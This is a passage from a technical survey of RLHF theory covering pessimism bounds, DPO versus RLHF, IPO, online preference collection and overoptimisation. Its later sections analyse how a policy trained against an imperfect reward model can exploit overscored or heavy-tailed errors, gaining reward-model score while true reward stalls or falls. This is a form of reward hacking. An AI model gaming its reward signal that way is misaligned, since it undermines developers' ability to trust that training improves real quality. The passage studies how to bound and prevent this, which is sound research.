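Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. They construct many prompts, each with one answer that may or may not be slightly better than the main alternative, and make the comparisons that would reveal which is better rare. If the difference is about as small as the estimation error, any method will pick the worse answer on a sizeable share of the prompts. So for every method there is a case with a coverage factor of at most Λ in which its policy falls short of the best one by at least a constant times Λ√(d/n), provided that n is large enough. The rewards in these cases are small, so the result does not show that the factor 1/γ is unavoidable.

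### The bound in numbers

For a reward model with d = 4,096 features, n = 50,000 comparisons and rewards between −5 and 5, √(d/n) is about 0.29 and 1/γ is about 150. With C and the coverage factor set to 1 and log(1/δ) ignored, the bound on suboptimality is about 43, but even the worst possible policy loses only 10.

This calculation uses the γ in Zhu and colleagues' main lemma, which is the slope at the largest reward. Their proof instead uses the slope at the largest gap between two rewards. That gap is 10 here, so 1/γ would be about 22,000.

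| | 1/γ as in the lemma | 1/γ as in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with 50,000 comparisons | 43 | 6,300 |
| Comparisons needed for a bound of 10 | 930,000 | 20 billion |
| Comparisons needed for a bound of 1 | 93 million | 2 trillion |

A coverage factor of 1 is also optimistic. The factor would be at most 1 if every comparison were between an answer from the best policy and one from the reference distribution, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from the weaker supervised models.

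Much of the bound's looseness comes from treating every comparison as if it fell on the flattest part of the logistic curve. If most reward gaps were around 1, the usual large-sample formula would put the typical error in a predicted gap at about 0.6, which is large but not absurd. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) attributes a similar exponential factor to the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model and notes that the factor disappears if the learner observes rewards directly. The theorem therefore shows how the guarantee improves with more data or better coverage, but developers cannot use it to decide whether 50,000 comparisons are enough.

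### Whether a KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary

In practice, RLHF includes a KL penalty, so it is not greedy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty has part of the effect of pessimism, because it discourages answers unlike those in the data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the penalty, developers can use the plain estimate and still get a good guarantee.

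The proof relies on the formula for the best policy from the first section. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no candidate for the best policy can make an answer more than exp(1/λ) times as likely as it was under the reference model. Comparisons of answers drawn from the reference model therefore cover every candidate to some extent. However, exp(1/λ) rises from about 2.7 when λ = 1 to about 22,000 when λ = 0.1.

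The number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε is then of order 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving the loss takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. This is because the loss under the penalised objective grows roughly with the square of the reward error when errors are small. By the identity in the first section, the loss equals λ times the KL divergence between the learned and the best policy. This product is approximately the variance of the reward error divided by 2λ. An error with a standard deviation of 0.1 across answers gives a loss of about 0.005 when λ = 1 and 0.05 when λ = 0.1. The loss includes the KL penalty as well as any shortfall in true reward. Wu and colleagues obtain the same rate without assuming Bradley–Terry, judging a policy by how well it does against its strongest opponent.

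The faster rate requires a strong enough penalty. In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove that the slower 1/ε² rate returns when the penalty is weak. Their penalty swaps the two policies in the usual divergence, but they note that the usual penalty behaves similarly.

The penalty does not remove the need for coverage either. In the four-answer example, if the reference model gives each answer 25% of the time, λ = 1, and B wins its only comparison with C, the learned policy gives A or B about 80% of the time. The best policy would do so 27% of the time. The learned policy therefore scores about 0.6 below the best policy on the penalised objective, and more comparisons of A with B do not reduce that gap. Wu and colleagues' result does not apply here, because the answers compared do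 not match the mix that the reference model or the best policy would produce. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), coverage of the best policy is necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed data set with a KL penalty.

Pessimism can still help where the penalty already gives the faster rate. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) covers tasks with several steps and a small number of possible situations. For these tasks, the penalty alone gives a bound that grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker and the task gets longer. Adding pessimism removes that exponential factor.

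Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even the faster rate is too pessimistic given the results that developers get. If a user sees only the top-ranked answer, the reward model just has to rank the right answer first. Kang proves that the number of comparisons needed then grows only with log(1/ε), provided that under every candidate reward function the best answer scores higher than all the others by at least some fixed margin. That assumption is hard to accept for free text, where a good answer usually has many near-copies of almost equal quality.

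### More general rewards and less reliable raters

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaces the weighted sum with any family of bounded functions that contains the true reward, and the logistic function with any known increasing curve. Its method keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one, then chooses the policy with the best worst case over those functions. The guarantee has the same form as before, with a measure of the family's size in place of d. For linear rewards it matches Zhu and colleagues' result up to logarithmic factors, and it depends in the same way on the flattest part of the curve.

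If the reference answers are the ones that raters compared, then with high probability the learned policy also does at least as well on average as those answers, even if the data don't cover any better answers.

Zhan and colleagues show that coverage must extend to whole answers. A data set may contain every step of a good answer without containing anything like the complete answer. If a good policy makes each word 1.1 times as likely as it is in the data, it can make a complete 100-word answer up to about 14,000 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that when the data cover good answers only word by word, in some cases every method suffers a loss that no amount of data can reduce. This is because a rater's choice depends on the whole answer, so it does not show which part was good.

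The method is computationally intractable in general because it requires searching for the best worst case over a large family of functions. Zhan and colleagues suggest turning the constraint into a penalty. *Toward Conservative Planning from Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning* offers a tractable pessimistic method for general families of functions.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, again assume linear rewards but let raters differ in sharpness. A rater's sharpness depends on recorded traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models, and can be negative for someone who tends to prefer worse answers. To separate sharpness from the scale of the rewards, they set the weight of one trait to 1. Their algorithm alternates between improving its estimates of the reward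 and of sharpness. The convergence proof requires a starting point close to the truth, sufficient variety in both raters and answers, and weak interaction between the two sets of estimates.

In large samples, the method gives a confidence interval for the reward of each answer. It was tested on 42,306 comparisons from the PRISM data set, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, using 2,048 fixed features from a small language model. For a request to write a film review, two answers had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not show which answer is better, though most developers would have recorded the first as better.

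For another request, which asked for a Bloody Mary recipe, the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71 and so favoured the first answer. That answer gave a recipe for a Bloody Maria, which contains tequila instead of vodka, while the other had the right drink but drifted into unrelated text. The interval measures uncertainty about the estimated reward if the model is correct. It cannot show whether the features and raters captured what the user asked for.

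They also applied a form of pessimism, using the lower end of the interval to select from up to 128 answers, and proved that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In their experiments, which used another reward model as the judge, pessimistic selection beat ordinary selection in 17 of 20 settings. The gains were mostly small, for example a score of 249.7 instead of 244.3 for the basic method with 128 answers.

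Protecting people's data also weakens the guarantee on the learned policy. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) add noise when training the reward model to hide the influence of any single record, and prove that this adds a separate term to the usual bound on suboptimality.

### Generalising to new prompts

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these analyses require more coverage than real data provide and assume exact policy optimisation. It instead shows that the policy produced by training on n prompts has suboptimality of at most order 1/√n on new prompts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

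But they assume that the true reward of every answer is available during training, and n counts prompts, not comparisons. Their bound therefore covers generalisation from one set of prompts to another and leaves out the error from learning what raters want. Another of their theorems shows that training on enough sufficiently varied prompts recovers the true weights exactly, which no finite number of noisy comparisons could guarantee. The analysis is better suited to tasks where a program checks the answers than to learning from raters, where one would have to add the reward model's error.

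Li and colleagues still need a form of coverage. Any part of an answer's features that the training prompts do not reach must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. The number of features does not appear explicitly in their bound, but the constant can be large if training barely explores some of the directions it does reach. They also show that making the optimisation error as small as the rest takes about n² updates if each update uses all the prompts, and about n⁴ if each uses one randomly chosen prompt. For the 31,000 prompts in the last stage of InstructGPT's training, that is about a billion updates in the first case and 10^18 in the second, so this part of the bound is also far from practice. They warn that relying on linear rewards in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

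### Fixed features and trained networks

The analyses by Zhu and colleagues, by Li and colleagues, and by Liu, Lu and Sun all assume fixed features. Developers usually adjust the whole network when training a reward model, so the features change too. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this was true of InstructGPT and that they fixed the features to simplify their analysis.

Changing the features during training can also change which answers the data covers. In the four-answer example, the data covered D because its difference from C had the same features as the difference between A and B. If training changed the features so that these differences no longer matched, the same comparisons might provide no information about D, and a penalty calculated from the old features would no longer be valid. Keeping the features fixed avoids this problem but makes realisability less plausible, because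 a weighted sum of features learned for predicting text may not be able to represent what raters value.

Zhan and colleagues' theorem covers any suitable family of functions, which formally includes neural networks. For a network, the measure of the family's size grows roughly with the number of adjustable parameters. With a billion parameters and 50,000 comparisons, the counterpart of √(d/n) is about 140 before multiplying by 1/γ. Trained networks evidently generalise better than the parameter count implies, but these theorems do not explain why. Zhu and colleagues list a valid confidence bound for slowly changing features as an open problem.

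## Why use reinforcement learning instead of fitting the comparisons directly

The guarantees so far assume that developers fit a reward model and then optimise a policy against it. The second stage takes a lot of compute, because the policy must keep generating new answers for the reward model to score. It also adds no information about what raters want, since the reward model is trained only on the comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the second stage and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

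### How DPO removes the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy in the first section, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x)

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute Z(x), but the term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences. What remains expresses the raters' choices in terms of the best policy and the reference model alone. Maximum likelihood then means finding the policy π that minimises

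loss(π) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( λ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − λ log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with λ log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward, in place of r. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function takes this form once we add a suitable constant for each prompt. These constants change neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so the substitution loses no generality.

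Suppose again that 73 of 100 raters prefer the first of two answers, and that the reference model is equally likely to give either. With λ = 1, DPO makes the first answer 2.7 times as likely as the second. With λ = 0.1, the ratio is about 21,000. RLHF with an exact reward model and exact optimisation gives the same ratios.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

If the policy can be any distribution over answers, RLHF and DPO agree even when raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO's best policy is then the one RLHF would reach with the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, if such a reward exists. DPO therefore reproduces the reward model's mistakes. In the earlier near-duplicate example, where A* beats A 95% of the time and both tie with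 B, either method would wrongly favour B over A.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly preferences violate the model. For three answers, it adds the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first. If each answer has a score, the sum is zero. For A*, A and B it is log 19, or about 2.9. The average square of this sum gives an upper bound on the part of DPO's excess loss that remains however large the network is. Under further boundedness assumptions, it also gives a lower bound. A separate reward model also assigns each answer a score, so it has the same limitation.

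*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum for any set of comparisons, however small or lopsided, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, the policy family contains the solution, and both optimisations are exact.

Real models may not meet these conditions. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out which method does better when either the family of reward models or the family of policies is too limited. The analysis assumes exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

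| | Policy family contains the best policy | Policy family does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward family contains the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| Reward family does not contain it | DPO at least as good | Either can be better |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF still learns the true reward and finds the best policy available. DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, which may not be the best policy available. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) identifies the same problem and proposes a modified loss, AuxDPO, to fix it.

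With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even if both families are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, because its parameterisation hides this simple structure. A reward model restricted to k features achieves error of order k log d / n. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, the second rate is about 50 times smaller, ignoring constants. However, fitting the restricted model involves searching over subsets of features. The more practical method they analyse penalises large weights and has a weaker error bound, of order √(k log d / n).

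### When one answer always wins

DPO can also lose the effect of its KL penalty. If one answer wins every comparison with another, the best-fitting reward gap between them is infinite, so DPO pushes the losing answer's probability towards zero. A larger λ changes how fast the gap grows with the ratio of probabilities, but it does not help because the best-fitting gap is still infinite.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this happens easily with small samples. An answer with a true win rate of 80% has a 51% chance of winning all three of its comparisons, and most answers appear in only one comparison. In one of their experiments, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. At every λ they tried, DPO converged to always giving A.

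In theory RLHF has the same flaw, since its best-fitting reward is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from it in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. On this view, the reward model helps partly because it fits the data imperfectly.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with an answer's average probability of beating an answer drawn from the comparison data. This probability never exceeds 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect, and its definition does not need the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is

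loss(π) = (1/n) Σ ( h − 1/(2λ) )², where h = log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )

DPO's loss on a comparison always falls as h grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a finite h. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred answer with probability 51% at λ = 10, 62% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% of the time in all three cases. In the three-answer experiment, the exact IPO solution for λ = 1 and a uniform reference model is 45% for A, 32% for B and 23% for C.

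IPO optimizes a different objective from RLHF, one based on an answer's average win rate. That rate depends on which other answers the answer is compared with, so adding weak or strong answers to the comparisons can change which policy is best.

### Answers that nobody compared

The proof that IPO has a single optimum requires the comparisons to include every answer the reference model can give. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate why with three answers, of which raters compare only two. The loss determines the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the third could have a probability of 1% or 98% without changing the loss.

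Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this weakness to prove a formal separation between DPO and RLHF. They assume that the learned reward is accurate on average for answers from the reference model, with mean squared error ε, and ask how much coverage each method needs.

For DPO, they prove that the loss under the penalised objective is of order C√ε if the reference model covers every policy in the family, meaning that no policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference model does. Without this condition, an accurate fit does not guarantee a small loss. In their counterexample, the reference model gives only the first two of three answers. Suppose that λ = 1 and DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both. The trained policy then gives those two answers a total probability of 90% and the third answer 10%, which makes the KL divergence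 infinite. At λ = 0.1, the same error would give the third answer 63%. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but C could still be extremely large.

RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so the penalty rises when the policy moves to answers the reference model rarely gives. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/λ. The reference model therefore only has to cover policies within that distance, and the loss is of order C′√ε, where C′ is the coverage factor for those policies alone. C′ is never larger than C, but it can grow exponentially as the allowed distance increases.

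The result depends on R, the bound on the reward model's scores. Song and colleagues concede that a reward model with unlimited scores could fail on the same counterexample by giving the third answer an enormous reward. They consider this unrealistic because developers usually clip or normalise the scores. The argument therefore favours bounded rewards and a penalty computed on fresh answers, but a developer could use the penalty without a reward model. Song and colleagues tested this by adding such a penalty to DPO. The change requires new answers from the policy but no new labels. On a summarisation task, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 42% to 46% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 44% to 51% for one with 2.8 billion. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 and from 69 to 49, respectively. The win rates remained below those that other researchers had reported for PPO.

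Moving probability to answers outside the data is sometimes desirable. DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely, which is possible because its loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely answers whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the first answer is best, but raters compare only the other two and prefer the second. DPO then raises the weight of the first feature and lowers that of the second. If each weight changes by 1, the probabilities go from 33% each to 67%, 24% and 9%, so the best answer gains although nobody rated it. If the features had been misleading, a bad answer could have gained in the same way.

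### Whether judging is easier than answering

Swamy and colleagues found that RLHF had an advantage even where their own theorem predicts none, so they looked for another explanation. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and loss throughout. The offline version applied DPO to the human comparisons. The online version trained a reward model on them, then drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and applied DPO to the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The online version won clearly when GPT-4o judged the summaries. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, without new human data. Because both versions used DPO, these experiments show the value of a reward model and newly sampled answers, but not of PPO or any other particular reinforcement learning algorithm.

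They then tested several explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training takes fewer steps | Same number of steps for both | Online still better |
| Offline training stays less close to the reference model | Same form of regularisation for both | Online still better |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many training prompts | Almost no further gain |
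| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Comparisons of answers from a single model only | An online round still improved the DPO policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | Separate reward models against DPO's implicit rewards | Separate models better, but on familiar kinds of answer too |

The last result supports part of the explanation but leaves open why separate reward models should judge familiar answers better. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that fresh answers are valuable in themselves, because the labels for those answers came from a reward model trained on the old comparisons.

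Swamy and colleagues propose that the advantage comes from judging being easier than answering. A few examples can teach the rule that a good route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs to know the right direction at every junction. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the words of an answer, and the probability of each word has to reflect the value of everything that could follow it. DPO therefore has to learn the policy, which is harder to learn than the rule for judging, directly from the comparisons. RLHF can learn a simple reward first, and then needs to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. If optimisation is exact and the policy family is rich enough, Swamy and colleagues prove that the result is the maximum likelihood policy within that smaller set.

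The theorem does not show that training finds simple rewards from fewer comparisons. For that, Swamy and colleagues rely on the general observation that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. They also tested their hypothesis's predictions. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. When the task was to write two-word summaries, which is barely harder than judging them, the online round added only about one percentage point. It added nothing when the reward was a score for word overlap with a hidden human summary, which makes judging as hard as writing.

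Coverage could also explain the two-word result, since there are far fewer two-word answers to cover. It explains the word-overlap result less easily, because those summaries had the usual length, but that result may have a different cause: a reward model that isn't given the human summary may be too inaccurate to help. The coverage hypothesis also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons. In the experiments, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points whether training used all the comparisons or only a small fraction, so the results do not show how many comparisons would be enough to eliminate it.

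### Collecting new comparisons during training

If raters also judge the new answers, training does gain information. The simplest way to use it is greedy sampling, which Wu and colleagues analysed both for this setting and for the fixed data sets of the previous section. In each round, the current policy generates one answer and the reference model generates another. A rater compares them, and the developer refits the reward model and switches to the policy that scores best under it. The total loss over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T.

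In ordinary bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes how well it did, the worst-case total shortfall grows with √T rather than log T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5. The difference comes from the KL penalty. After t comparisons, the error in the estimated reward is typically of order 1/√t. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the top answer, so a small error can make the learner pick the wrong one, with a shortfall proportional to the error. Summing 1/√t over all rounds gives growth of order √T. With the penalty, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the error, as in the previous section, and summing 1/t gives growth of order log T.

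The penalty also removes the need for deliberate exploration. Bandit algorithms usually add a bonus for rarely tried options, since a greedy learner might abandon a good one after a few unlucky results. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under the penalty gives each answer at least exp(−1/λ) times its probability under the reference model, so it keeps sampling from all the answers the reference model can produce.

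This protection weakens quickly as λ falls, and the bound on the total loss grows in proportion to exp(1/λ). The theorem also requires that the true reward be among the candidates and that uncertainty about the candidates shrink as data accumulate. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with six possible answers, greedy sampling did slightly worse than methods with an exploration bonus, though its loss grew at a similar rate.

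In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied a version of DPO in which the current policy writes both answers in every comparison. Each batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so its answers resemble the best policy's more closely and the next batch is more informative. Earlier analyses had treated coverage as fixed.

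The bounds below assume that the best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(θ·φ), where φ is a list of known features and θ is a list of weights of size at most R. Let C be the worst-case coverage factor at the start and ε the permitted error in the weights. In the worst case, any method that uses only comparisons of the reference model's answers needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. DPO with fresh comparisons needs the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), up to further logarithmic factors. With R = 5, C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the first method needs about 100,000 comparisons and DPO with fresh comparisons needs about 4,000, ignoring constants and the further logarithmic factors.

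The first batch still has to contain on the order of C comparisons, because its answers come from the reference model. Fresh sampling therefore doesn't make up for a reference model that almost never gives a good answer. Kim and colleagues show that drawing half of each batch from a specially designed set of prompts and answers removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. However, computing that set requires going through every possible prompt, which is impractical for a language model.

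These fast rates require raters to provide new comparisons throughout training and to follow the assumed model. Kim and colleagues assume that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Wu and colleagues also cover more general preferences, but the true choice probabilities must belong to the family being fitted and stay the same from round to round. If another AI system labels the new answers, the policy converges to that system's preferences, as Kim and colleagues note. The last stage of InstructGPT's training used no new comparisons, so neither result applies to it.

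## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model

Developers fit a reward model mostly on answers from the reference model or a similar one, but training then moves the policy towards the answers that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. Overrated answers can take up a growing share of the policy's output as training continues, until the true reward falls while the score is still rising. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

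### One overscored answer

Suppose every answer to a prompt has a true reward of 0. The reward model scores all of them correctly except one, which it scores as 10. The reference model gives that answer once in 10,000 times, so the reward model looks accurate on the reference model's answers, with a root-mean-square error of only 0.1.

With λ = 1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probability of the overscored answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, before rescaling. That answer then has a weight of 2.2, and all the other answers together have a weight of 1.0. The optimal policy therefore gives the overscored answer 69% of the time, and its KL divergence is about 5.7 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural).

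| KL weight λ | Probability of the overscored answer | Average score | Average true reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 0.73 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 69% | 6.9 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 10.0 | 0 | 9.2 |

The policy changes abruptly near λ = 1.1. In general, an answer that starts with probability p and is overscored by e gets most of the optimised policy's probability once e/λ exceeds log(1/p). Rarity gives little protection, because an answer ten times rarer needs only 2.3λ more overscoring.

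True reward stays at 0 here because all the answers are equally good. If the overscored answer had a true reward of −3 and still scored 10, the policy for λ = 1 would be the same, but its true reward would be −2.1.

### When a KL penalty bounds the damage

A change-of-measure inequality bounds an average under one distribution by quantities measured under another. The version that suits the KL penalty, due to Donsker and Varadhan, holds for any function f of the answer:

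E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)]

Let e be the reward model's error, meaning an answer's score minus its true reward. Setting f = e/λ and multiplying by λ gives

E_π[e] ≤ λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ log E_ref[exp(e/λ)]

The first term on the right is the penalty that the policy already pays. If training has worked at all, the policy's score minus this penalty is at least the reference model's score, since the policy could have stayed where it was. It follows that

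fall in true reward below the reference model ≤ λ log E_ref[exp(e/λ)] − E_ref[e]

For errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the bound is s²/(2λ), which matches the earlier expression for the loss from small errors. With s = 0.1 and λ = 1, it is 0.005. The errors in the rare-answer example have the same typical size, but there the bound is 0.03 at λ = 2, 1.2 at λ = 1 and 5.4 at λ = 0.5. The bound depends on the average of exp(e/λ), in which a single large error can outweigh thousands of small ones. Tests of reward models usually report an average error or the share of pairs ranked correctly, and the average of exp(e/λ) cannot be calculated from either.

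By the same inequality, if the errors under the reference model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average error under the policy exceeds the average under the reference model by at most s√(2·KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) applies such inequalities to the reward itself to explain why reward gains in experiments grow with the square root of the KL divergence. It concludes that this pattern results from the reward's tails under the reference model, regardless of the alignment problem.

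### Heavy-tailed errors

The average of exp(e/λ) can also be infinite, which makes the bound uninformative. This happens when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what a KL penalty can achieve in that case.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as you like. Such a policy can be built by raising the probability of scores above some high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. For example, if a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, scores above 10,000 average 15,000. Raising their probability from one in a trillion to one in 1,000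 therefore adds about 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million and a probability of one in 100,000, the same gain requires only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding x fell as exp(−x) instead, raising the probability of scores above 10,000 to one in 1,000 would require about 10 nats, and a higher threshold would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

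A policy can earn an enormous score from the reward model while giving ordinary answers almost all the time. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed but the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's true reward ends up no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

They also prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as λ shrinks. A weaker penalty therefore eventually leads to better answers despite the errors.

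To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, which resemble real training more closely, Starling's scores also looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats, so the search found nothing like the theorem's exploit, which gains high reward with little divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

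The negative theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophic case, but in the rare-answer example an error of at most 10 is still enough to ruin a policy.

The positive theorem assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of the true reward, which is probably false. For example, a reward model might judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large, unbiased, light-tailed errors on middling ones. Very high scores would then go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting on the score would yield middling answers no matter how strong the selection is.

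### Why a low test error is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that if a reward model's error on the data distribution is low enough, a policy optimised against it will be close to optimal under the true reward. But for any fixed level of error, there are some realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still produce a very poor policy. They showed that similar problems remain with the kind of regularisation used in RLHF.

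These findings are compatible because "sufficiently low" depends on how rare the relevant answers are. If the typical error under the reference model is ε, the error on an answer with probability p can be as large as ε/√p. With a typical error of 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 on an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples, but it can reach 10 on an answer that appears once in 100 million.

With a KL penalty, an overscored answer can dominate the policy's output only if its probability under the reference model is above a certain threshold, but this gives limited protection. If the reward model overscores an answer by 10 and the penalty weight λ is 1, the threshold is about one in 22,000. An error on an answer at that threshold contributes 0.07 to the typical error, which a good test could detect. If λ is 0.1, the threshold is about 10^−44, so a test would have to certify a typical error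 below about 10^−21 to rule out such an error.

### What a chi-squared penalty guarantees

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of how far a policy may stray. Their alternative starts from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

E_π[|e|] ≤ √C(π) · √E_ref[e²], where C(π) = E_π[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The first factor on the right measures how badly the reference model covers the policy. The second is the typical error under the reference model, which training on comparisons can make small. In the rare-answer example with λ = 1, C(π) is about 4,700 and its square root is 69. Multiplying 69 by the typical error of 0.1 gives 6.9, which is exactly the amount by which the score overstates the true reward. KL divergence is only 5.7 because it averages the logarithm of the same ratio.

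The chi-squared divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalising it controls the quantity that matters. With this penalty in place of the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by

1 + ( r(y) − r̄ ) / λ

where r̄ is the average score under the reference model, as long as this factor is nowhere negative. The factor grows in proportion to the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

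| KL or chi-squared weight λ | Overscored answer, KL penalty | Overscored answer, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 1.0% |

Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. They replace the logarithm of π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. The logarithm corresponds to a small KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the derivation of DPO still works.

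They prove that, with a suitable λ and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here true rewards lie between 0 and R, V limits the gaps between implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The only coverage term in the bound is that of π*, as in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for pessimism. But this result also applies to general families of policies, and the method is practical to run. The guarantee for DPO depends instead on the coverage of the worst-covered policy in the family.

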